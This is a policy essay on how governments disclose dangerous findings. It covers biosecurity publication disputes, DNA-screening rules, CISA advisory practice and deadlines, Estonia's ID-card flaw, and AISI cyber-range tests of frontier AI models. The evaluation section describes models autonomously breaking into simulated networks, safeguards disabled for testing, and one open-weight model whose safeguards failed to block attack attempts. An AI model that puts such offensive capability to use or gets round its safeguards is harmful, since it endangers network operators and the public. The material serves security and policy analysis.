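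The paper gave officials and industry specific claims to debate. State governments could press the processors they regulated, and processors could weigh a one-cent cost against an estimate of lives lost. The industry could also reply in public. Many processors had voluntarily changed their methods since the attacks of September 2001, and Wein accepted that the estimated death toll might have to come down as a result, a revision that secrecy would have delayed.

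It is less clear whether publication made milk safer. Alberts predicted that it would, but processors had begun to make changes before the paper appeared. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association set out the industry's doubts about disclosure in a chapter of the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. The delay probably protected very little, since Wein had already described the scenario in the *New York Times* in May. PNAS could perhaps have cut the quantities without weakening the case for better pasteurisation, but other researchers would then have been unable to check the estimated death toll.

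Still, the case for publishing was stronger here than for the flu papers, because a known group of companies could reduce the danger with a cheap, existing method. The flu papers' benefits depended on a surveillance system that a third of the board thought could not use the findings in time.

### Arguments for caution, and the replies

Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of a fact depends on who might use it, so they reject a single scale from open to secret. An easily discovered fact is fairly safe to share if the likely attackers are a few skilled groups, since they probably know it or soon will. Publishing the same fact is risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because most of them would never have worked it out alone. They also advise asking which missing piece is hardest to find, because a result that supplies it is far more dangerous than one that supplies a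 piece anybody could look up.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has taken the argument for caution further. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018), he discussed a team that had built horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Specialists already knew this was possible, but most other people learned it only after the team published its paper and journalists explained what it implied. Esvelt argues that one well-meaning scientist can release such knowledge and nobody can take it back. He told readers that he had deliberately left the citations out of his own most alarming paragraph because each link makes scattered dangerous information easier to find.

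He does not want secrecy everywhere. Before he and his colleagues published their work on gene drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population, they consulted experts from several fields. The experts agreed that a gene drive would be hard to misuse because it spreads slowly, anyone can detect it by sequencing, and a later one can overwrite it. The team then published in detail. The same standard is useful for a government, because details are much safer to release when defenders can see an attack coming and undo it.

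Defenders of openness reply that secrecy also leaves well-meaning people ignorant. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could modify smallpox in the same way. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Critics answered that the result was predictable and that the team should never have done the experiment.

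Secrecy can also delay the correction of a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence pending a treatment, which left few laboratories able to work on one. When others eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. Commenting on the episode, the biologist Paul Keim said there was "an ethical imperative to enable others to counter potential harm with good".

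These replies are persuasive when a finding is uncertain, or when others could stumble into the danger by accident. They are much weaker for a confirmed method with clear steps, because it is possible to warn other laboratories what to avoid without giving them the steps. The replies also apply to December's encryption findings, which outsiders could not check.

### US research policy in 2026

Esvelt, like Lewis and colleagues, wanted reviewers to consider these hazards before an experiment, while it could still be changed. The NSABB had said the same in 2012, and US policy has moved a long way in that direction. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research (research that people could use for good or harm). It bars federal funding for work that makes a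 biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project might fall into that category, an independent body reviews it first, normally within 90 days.

The policy counts information hazards as a possible harm. Researchers whose work needs review must write a plan for reducing the risks, which can include warning a journal before they submit a paper. The policy suggests only that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, adds that the government does not intend to impede publishing. The policy does not set up the controlled-access system that the NSABB called for 14 years earlier.

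Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins and one of Lewis's co-authors, said the policy would chill all research on infectious disease. If she is right, some of the lost research will be on defences.

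The funding ban excludes most purely computational research, including the development of AI models. Instead, a White House office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Advance review would be difficult for AI anyway, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it is trained. But an evaluator can decide before a test begins who will receive the results and how much the public will see.

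### What safety institutes publish about biology and chemistry

Safety institutes have to decide what to withhold whenever they test whether a model could help someone misuse biology or chemistry. They usually publish an overall result and a comparison with human experts, and keep the questions and answers private. In May 2024, for example, the UK's AISI reported that several models had answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

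This format withholds the test questions, which are the data hazard, and releases the idea, much as the NSABB first wanted to do with the H5N1 research. Withholding works better here because hardly any reader needs the questions. Keeping them private also keeps the test valid, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

But a total score can hide the result that matters most. Suppose 20 of 600 questions concern the one step most amateurs fail. If the last model got all 20 wrong and a new one gets them all right, the total rises by only 3.3 percentage points, assuming nothing else changes. By Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, that small rise could be more dangerous than a 20-point gain on textbook questions. An institute could tell the public whether models had improved on the hardest steps without naming the steps, and give the specifics to the government and the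 developer.

A high score also doesn't mean a beginner could do the work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and seldom write it down. An institute should therefore say whether it tested a model's answers or a person's success in the laboratory with the model's help.

The way officials present a model's score can itself do harm. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. A headline saying that a named model "beats experts at bioweapons" would frighten people who can do nothing about it and point would-be attackers to that model.

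### Advice for DNA suppliers and laboratories

Companies that make DNA can act on a biology score in a way that households can't. Laboratories order synthetic DNA online or make it on a benchtop machine. Esvelt argued in 2018 that most groups able to assemble a virus from pieces of DNA could not make the pieces themselves, so a supplier that checks its orders can stop them. At the time, checks were voluntary, and about a fifth of the market had none.

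In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a law requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The White House issued a policy on 5 November that meets part of this request. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone who uses federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA or a benchtop machine for making it will have to use an approved supplier. Approved suppliers must send orders to a screener that NIST has verified, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

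The Chinese news article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. In it, Esvelt welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gronvall noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages makers to offer trade-ins. NIST also has a lot to do quickly without assured funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the rules to other buyers.

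If a government announced that AI had become much better at helping with dangerous biology, it could give each group something different. The table shows one possible division.

| Reader | Public advice | What to send privately |
|---|---|---|
| DNA suppliers | Check every order and every customer, whoever is paying | Sequences and ordering patterns to look for |
| Laboratories | Buy from approved suppliers, control access to benchtop machines, ask about trading in old ones | Signs that someone is targeting them |
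| AI companies | Strengthen safeguards on biology questions | Test questions and ways round the safeguards |
| Hospitals and health agencies | Review plans and supplies for an outbreak | The disease of concern, if there is one |
| Households | Nothing new to do | Nothing |

The last row will feel inadequate to an official facing a worried public, but it is better than advising people to stockpile food or medicine, which would cost them money and suggest that an attack was near.

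Public advice to suppliers can also help criminals. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a criminal should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. But the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, because buyers need one. A criminal can look for companies missing from it, much as Valsorda looked for curves missing from NSA's. The department should say that an unlisted supplier may still check its orders. When officials test suppliers with fake orders, they can publish the overall pass rate and tell each company its own result.

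### How far the comparison with computing goes

Biological defences are much slower to build than software patches. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) that private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. About twenty years later, the US made checks compulsory for some buyers. Screening is only one defence. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

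| | Software flaw | Weakness in encryption | AI help with biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | Often days, once a patch exists | Years | Years, and never completely |
| Who has to act | The maker, then each operator | Almost every organisation | DNA suppliers, laboratories, health services |
| What an attacker needs besides the details | Often just a computer | Perhaps a government's resources | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials |
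| Danger of the details after the repair | Low where people have installed the patch | Low for new messages, high for recorded ones | Still high |

The last row matters most for a decision to withhold. An embargo on a software flaw can end when the patch is out, because the details then lose most of their value to an attacker. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous keeps its value for as long as people can catch the disease. An agency can't plan to publish such a method later, so it needs a way to share it with a few defenders indefinitely.

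The agency also cannot count on the secret lasting. Even at 5.7% a year, the lowest rediscovery rate in the 2017 software studies, there would be a 44% chance of someone else finding the same thing within ten years. The rate in biology may well be different. The sensible response is to start building defences early, issue a general warning if funding them requires one, and keep the method unpublished.

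The likely attackers also differ. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC expected only governments to be able to exploit the December weakness. Such attackers are few and skilled, and probably read NSA's advisory as closely as Valsorda did, so hiding an easy clue from them gains little. In biology, the growing worry is that AI could help less skilled people through the hardest steps, so Esvelt's refusal to gather public facts in one place makes more sense there. A cyber agency that copied his caution in full would often leave administrators without the version numbers they need.

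One argument for publishing the flu papers was that H5N1 could evolve the abilities they described without anyone's help, so withholding the mutations from health officials might have helped the virus. This argument has no counterpart in computing, because a weakness in encryption does no harm until a person uses it.

Computing also has some of the arrangements the NSABB lacked, such as the PHP group's staged sharing and the classified channel between NSA and the NCSC. Many DNA suppliers, though, are private companies with no security clearances, spread across several countries. A government that expects to find something dangerous in a biology test should agree with these suppliers now on who will receive the details and how.

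## Writing advice for a specific weakness

Once an agency has decided which details to publish, it has to turn them into instructions that an administrator can follow and check. An advisory on a named weakness usually has eight parts: the affected products, the severity, any evidence of exploitation, the fix, an interim mitigation, a way to detect attacks, a deadline and a contact. An advisory on a flaw found by AI needs the same parts, because the repair is the same. The main difference is that readers may have less time to act.

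### The eight parts in a Windows advisory

On 14 January 2020, Microsoft patched CVE-2020-0601, a Windows flaw that NSA had found and reported. (A CVE number is a public label for a single flaw.) Microsoft had never before publicly credited NSA with finding a flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *PoC Exploits Released for Crypto Vulnerability Found by NSA* (2020). NSA published its own advisory that day, *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020), and CISA sent civilian federal agencies an emergency order, *ED 20-02* (2020). Together, the advisory and the order cover all eight parts.

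The flaw let an attacker forge certificates. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the owner of a key picks a secret number *d* and multiplies an agreed starting point *G* by it to get the public key, *Q* = *dG*. Nobody should be able to work back from *Q* to *d*. But Windows recognised a trusted organisation by its *Q* without properly checking that the certificate used the agreed *G*. A forger could replace *G* with *Q*, so that the secret number was 1, and then sign anything in that organisation's name.

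NSA listed the affected products as Windows 10, Windows Server 2016 and 2019, and any application that relies on Windows to check certificates. Readers can easily miss the last group. A good list also helps people find out whether they have the product. CISA's October 2025 alert about a flaw in Windows Server Update Service, which distributes updates inside an organisation, included a command that shows whether a server has the service installed. *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a page from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors, reproduces the alert.

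NSA conveyed the flaw's severity by explaining that an attacker could pose as a trusted website or pass off malicious software as a trusted company's. That is more useful than the word "severe" on its own. CISA knew of no attacks, but warned that people could work out the flaw from the patch.

The fix was to install all of that month's Windows patches. NSA advised organisations that could not update every machine automatically to prioritise those that other machines depend on, such as web servers and the servers that manage logins, along with any that are exposed to the internet or that administrators use regularly.

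NSA suggested proxies, which some organisations already use to inspect web traffic, as an interim mitigation. A proxy that does not rely on Windows to check certificates can reject a forged one before it reaches an unpatched machine. This helped only organisations that already had such a proxy, and only with traffic that passed through it. Neal Ziring, technical director of NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, wrote in *A Very Important Patch Tuesday* that no such measure was complete or fully reliable. Guidance also needs to say when a mitigation can end. In the 2025 alert, CISA told administrators who could not update at once to turn off the service or block two network ports, and to keep that measure in place until they had installed the update.

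NSA's detection advice was unusually precise and, to a cryptographer, came close to describing the flaw. It gave commands for printing a certificate's contents and explained how to read the result. A certificate is harmless if it names a standard curve, or if it spells out parameters that all match those of a standard curve. It is suspicious if only some of them match, especially if it contains a trusted organisation's public key.

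NSA set no deadline, but CISA gave agencies ten business days, until 29 January, and wanted a progress report after three. It advised them to disconnect from the network any machine they could not patch in time. NSA listed separate phone numbers for technical questions and for the press, and CISA gave one address for help with the order and another for reporting a suspected break-in.

Exploit code was public by 16 January, two days after the patch, according to WaterISAC's *Proof-of-Concept Exploit Code Now Publicly Available for Critical Microsoft CryptoAPI Spoofing Vulnerability* (2020), a notice for water utilities. Kudelski Security, a Swiss firm, published some of the code and set up a demonstration website with a forged certificate that Windows trusted. The firm argued that few criminals could use the code, since an attacker would need to control the victim's network. But SecurityWeek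 reported that another researcher had released code for signing malicious files. A criminal can send someone a file without controlling their network.

NSA's detection advice may have saved the exploit writers a few hours, but they could also study the patch, and NSA had predicted in the advisory that skilled attackers would understand the flaw "very quickly". The advice gave administrators who were still patching a way to spot forged certificates in the week the exploit code appeared. Publishing it before a patch was available would have been a serious mistake.

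### Filling the parts when the finding is secret

Most of an advisory can survive secrecy in some form, although the replacements are broader and cost readers more work.

| Part | Normal content | Replacement if the finding is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Affected products | Names and version numbers | A wide class of equipment, or everything outside a standing approved list |
| Severity | What an attacker can do | Which kinds of data or service are at risk, and from whom |
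| Exploitation | Known attacks, with a date | The same, unless it would tip off an intruder |
| Fix | The version to install | An approved replacement, or the latest update for the whole class |
| Interim mitigation | One setting to change | A general measure, such as cutting off access from the internet |
| Detection | Signs of this attack | Signs of any break-in, with the specific ones sent privately |
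| Deadline | A date | The same |
| Contact | A phone number and address | The same, with staff who know what they may say |

Including a contact in the advice matters more when the weakness is secret, because readers will have questions that the text can't answer. If a hospital calls to ask whether its scanners are at risk, the person who answers needs an agreed reply.

CISA wrote something close to this kind of notice in October 2025, after hackers linked to a foreign state stole source code and information about vulnerabilities from F5, which makes network equipment. Nobody knew for sure which flaws the thieves would use first. CISA ordered agencies to list all their F5 BIG-IP products, check whether anyone could reach the management pages from the internet, install the latest updates by 22 or 31 October depending on the product, disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported,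 and report by 29 October what they had done. Administrators could do all of this without knowing about any of the flaws. CISA did name the manufacturer, though, which narrowed the search.

### How agencies rank urgency

Administrators usually don't have time to fix every flaw. The common 0-to-10 severity scores are only a partial guide to which to fix first, because a severe flaw may attract no attackers or sit on a machine that outsiders cannot reach. Attackers were using fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities, according to a CISA study cited in Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024).

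CISA responded in 2021 by creating the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, to which it later added the PHP and MONAI Label flaws. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* gives three conditions for an entry: the flaw must have a CVE number, attackers must have used it, and a remedy must exist. Civilian federal agencies then had to repair each listed flaw by CISA's deadline.

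On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that system with *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive that considers more than known attacks. It gave agencies until 7 December to adopt the new timelines. The directive uses a decision tree based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, a method in which a few questions about a flaw lead to an action instead of a score. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from the security centre that developed the method, sets out the four questions:

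1. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
2. Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
3. Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
4. Would they gain partial or total control?

The answers give these deadlines, where "check" means that the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in.

| | Partial control, hard to automate | Total control, hard to automate | Partial control, easy to automate | Total control, easy to automate |
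|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **In KEV, not exposed** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| **In KEV, exposed** | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

The PHP flaws let an attacker take control of a public web server without a password, and were probably easy to exploit automatically. Under the tree, they would have received a three-day deadline on the day the patch came out, before CISA knew of any attack. Adding them to KEV the following Monday would have kept that deadline and added the search for intruders. For that search, CISA advises agencies to save the contents of a computer's memory before patching, since they are lost when the power goes off, and to finish a report within 72 hours, according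 to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

If a flaw outside KEV is easy to automate and gives total control, an agency can extend its deadline from three days to 60 by taking the machine off the internet. This is useful for an old system that nobody can patch in three days.

AI is most likely to change the answer to the third question. When an attack that once needed a skilled person becomes easy to automate, the deadline for an exposed machine falls from 60 days to 14 if the attack gives partial control, and from 14 days to three if it gives total control. However, "reliably" is a high bar, and the AI agents that broke into MONAI Label failed against most of their other targets. CISA publishes answers to every question except exposure for each CVE number, so it can decide once for everybody whether an attack can be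 reliably automated.

The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and worried that people would mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. It also noted that the guidance does not cover attacks that begin before a flaw enters KEV, or flaws that have no patch. Some private companies will have to work faster anyway, because FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, made its own matching rules mandatory from the same date in December.

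The tree cannot rank December's encryption findings, which have no public CVE number and no patch. In such cases, officials have to choose a date themselves and explain the choice.

### Whether deadlines speed repair

Bitsight, which scans organisations' internet-facing systems, found that organisations fixed half of KEV-listed flaws within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws, according to The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster*. Dark Reading reported that organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were in KEV, but medium-severity ones hardly any faster.

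These figures don't show that the deadlines caused the difference. A flaw enters KEV because criminals are using it, so it also attracts news coverage and warnings from the maker. Most organisations have no legal duty to meet CISA's deadlines. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative* reports that CISA credits the catalogue with considerably speeding up patching at federal agencies, but CISA was judging its own programme.

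Even 174 days is far too slow when exploit code appears in two. Organisations also fully repaired a smaller share of KEV flaws in 2025 than the 38% of the year before, according to Verizon figures in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04 FAQ vulnerability remediation impact* (2026). A list helps people choose what to fix first, but it doesn't give them more staff to make the repairs.

### Estonia's identity cards

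A deadline has more force when something stops working once it passes. In 2017 Estonia had to fix a weakness in the identity cards that more than half its population used to sign in to public and private services and to sign legal documents. The cards' chips, made by the German company Infineon, generated RSA keys badly, so someone with enough computing power could calculate a card's private key from its public one. The weakness, known as ROCA, affected at least a billion chips worldwide.

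Czech researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) learned of it only on 30 August, from the researchers. Six days later RIA warned the public in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). RIA said that almost 750,000 cards were affected, that cards issued before 16 October 2014 used a different chip, and that Mobile-ID, the phone-based alternative, was safe. It called the risk "theoretical". It had also restricted access to the database of public keys, which was sensible because an attacker needs the public key to begin, but people who had already received a signed document could still have the signer's key.

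Estonia had about two months before the researchers published in full. Engineers wrote an update that switched the cards from RSA to elliptic curves, which the chips already supported. RIA released the update on 25 October. The next day, it announced in *E-services are preparing for ID-card updating* (2017) that it would suspend unrenewed certificates in the second week of November. It asked health workers to wait before updating because some of their systems could not yet read updated cards.

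The plan lasted a week. The full research showed that the attack was easier than officials had believed, and RIA heard of malware designed to exploit the flaw but did not know whether it worked. After a cabinet meeting of more than five hours on 2 November, the government decided to suspend the certificates of about 760,000 cards at midnight the following day, as ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight* reported. The cards remained valid as physical identification, and owners could restore the digital functions by updating them from home or at a police service point.

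The daily averages below come from dividing the new renewals by the days since the previous count.

| Date | Cards renewed | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2017 | Nearly 40,000 | 5,000, counting from 25 October |
| 6 November | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| 9 November | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 December | 327,000 | 5,000 |
| 28 March 2018 | 471,000 | 1,300 |
| 31 March | 494,000 | 7,700 |

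Renewals rose sharply around both cut-offs, the suspension in November and the permanent cancellation on 1 April. The first rise is hard to interpret because the main renewal campaign had begun only on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems. The system could serve only a thousand people at once, so many who wanted to update earlier could not. By March there was no such queue, so the approaching deadline probably caused the second rise.

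Owners eventually renewed 65% of the suspended cards and 95% of those in electronic use, according to *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The second figure is the better measure of success because most owners who did not renew had not used their cards online for a year. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), RIA called for electronic alternatives to the card because many services could no longer fall back on paper and handwritten signatures. It thought the damage would have been much worse if the chips had supported only one cryptographic method. It also credited Estonia's ability to suspend certificates, while other countries had to revoke theirs. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said the state needed more capacity to update cards, according to ERR News' *Ratas*.

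The first part of an advisory needs a test that readers can apply to their own equipment, such as a chip model or an issue date. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) drew on interviews with 41 Estonian experts involved in the response. They recalled that an earlier Austrian notice, about the same flaw in a private company's card, was worded so generally that the Estonians who read it did not realise it concerned their own cards. The EU's cybersecurity agency praised the technical detail in Estonia's own notice, but several countries with the same chips did not properly understand it either. The interviewees also said that the European notification system was built for incidents, and that nobody had planned for a serious weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

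Critics objected to the official reassurances. The *Estonian eID article* (2017) from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, pointed out that RIA still described the cards as safe on 16 October, less than three weeks before they were suspended. RIA already knew in September that the research would be published in full, so it could have avoided some of this criticism by stating then what would make it suspend the cards.

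### When there is no quick fix

Estonia could repair most cards with a download. When a repair requires years of replacing equipment, as with the methods on NSA's December list, the agency needs to tell people what order to do the work in.

An organisation should begin with an inventory. Estonia could identify the weak cards by issue date because the state had issued them all, but few organisations have such well-ordered records. A useful inventory lists each system, the method it uses, who can update it, how long its data must stay secret and when the organisation expects to replace it. A small firm can get most of this by asking its main suppliers.

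The next step is to protect the secrets that must last longest. Cryptographers often use a rule that they credit to the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let *M* be the years an organisation needs to replace a system, *L* the years its information must stay secret, and *Z* the years until an attacker can break the old method. The organisation has a problem if

*M* + *L* > *Z*

Suppose an encryption method will take four years to replace and will be broken in ten. Medical records that must stay private for 30 years are at risk, because a record sent just before the replacement needs protection until year 34. Business deal terms that stay sensitive for two years are not, since they need protection only until year six.

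Nobody outside a small group can estimate *Z* for a secret weakness, and for a foreign intelligence agency it might already be zero. The order of work that the rule gives is still useful. If a hospital replaces its records system in the first year instead of the fourth, an eavesdropper collects three fewer years of readable records. The rule does not suit digital signatures, but an organisation can rank those by how long the device that checks them will remain in use.

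While the work goes on, people need an approved stopgap. An agency should name the setting, say what it protects and give the condition for removing it, or staff under pressure may invent something worse. The larger RSA keys that NSA accepted in December are one example. Another is an alternative service such as Mobile-ID, which gained about 26,000 users during the Estonian crisis and let them keep signing in whatever happened to their cards.

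Finally, organisations should stop buying equipment that will cause the same problem. A buyer can ask whether the maker can replace the cryptographic method remotely, how many devices it can update in a day, and whether the device already contains a second method. The last question would have been useful in Estonia, which switched its cards to elliptic curves to escape a weakness in their RSA keys. Nine years later, many cryptographers suspect that some elliptic curves are the weaker choice.

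### A sample advisory

The product, dates and flaw below are invented. The three-day deadline is the one CISA's decision tree gives for a flaw that is exposed, is easy to exploit automatically and gives an attacker total control, but that nobody has exploited yet.

> **Ostrel Gateway: install version 6.4 by Friday 12 March**
>
> Issued Tuesday 9 March 2027, 14:00 UTC
>
> **Affected:** Ostrel Gateway 6.0 to 6.3, which staff use to reach an office network from home. The version number appears at the bottom of the sign-in page. Version 5 does not have this flaw.
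>
> **Risk:** An attacker on the internet can take full control of the gateway without a password.
>
> **Attacks so far:** We know of none. An AI system found the flaw in a test, so others may find it soon.
>
> **If you cannot update today:** Disconnect the gateway from the internet until you have installed version 6.4.
>
> **Signs of a break-in:** Administrator accounts that nobody recognises. Save the logs before you update.
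>
> **What to do**
>
> - **Makers of products that contain Ostrel Gateway:** Send your customers an update that includes version 6.4.
> - **Hospitals, banks, utilities and other critical services:** Update the gateways that face the internet first.
> - **Small firms:** Ask whoever runs your IT, "Do we use Ostrel Gateway, and is it on version 6.4?"
> - **Households:** You do not need to do anything.
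> - **Researchers:** Report any related flaw to Ostrel privately before you publish it.
>
> **Contact:** Call our 24-hour incident line about a suspected break-in, or Ostrel support for help with the update.

The advice mentions AI in one sentence because it helps explain the short deadline. The agency can give the small firm the exact question to ask its IT supplier, because the supplier will know the answer even if the firm's owner has never heard of Ostrel.

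If Ostrel had no fix and the agency had to keep the name Ostrel secret, the notice could cover remote-access gateways of every make. The agency would tell operators to list their gateways, install the latest updates, block access to the management pages from the internet and disconnect any gateway that its maker no longer supports. The small firm would ask, "Can anyone on the internet reach the settings page of our remote-access system?" Households would still not need to do anything.

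## Writing advice for a general rise in AI capability

Readers of the Ostrel notice can fix the problem by installing version 6.4. When an AI model becomes better at breaking into networks of every kind, an agency has no equivalent fix to offer. It has to work out from a test result which defences have become more urgent, then persuade people to act without a specific flaw to point to. The UK's AISI had to do this in April 2026, after testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

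### What AISI found in April

In one of its two kinds of test, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Models had five tries at each of the harder tasks, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per try. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task, the kind that usually requires ten years' experience. Mythos succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

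Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real break-in combines many, so AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, which AISI named The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route, which includes stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs operate. The route has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

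Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving near that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

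Ten attempts is a small sample, so by a standard statistical estimate, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. An attacker can also try again, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

In a real company, though, somebody might notice the first attempt. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize Mythos for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

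### Later tests

These results went out of date within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anthropic had given AISI this version without announcing a new model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any strong new model may need a new notice, even if nobody designed it for hacking.

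Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and no company can switch it off. How soon attackers would have a model like this one therefore depended on how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A full attempt at The Last Ones also cost less with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had then tested, at an estimated $46 compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

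Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best of the American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models wrote attacks that could run any code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. But Kimi K3 did finish The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

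The newest result is more serious than any of these. On 1 December, AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It represents the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network every time they completed a run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

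Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate above about 75% under the same conditions. A company with decent security can no longer be as confident as it could be after April that AISI's warning does not apply to it. However, Zero Energy also had no security team watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

American agencies may publish less about such tests. They had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). If a public warning is based on a classified test, it becomes even more important for the warning to state the test conditions, because readers cannot look them up.

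### Describing the test to the public

The headline "AI hacks company network in all 12 attempts" would be accurate but would mislead almost everyone who read it. Most readers would want to know whether a criminal could do the same with a chatbot that is already on sale. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards on both Astra models, so the result shows what the models can do without them. Someone using the public version would first have to get round those safeguards. Safeguards on an open-weight model offer much less protection.

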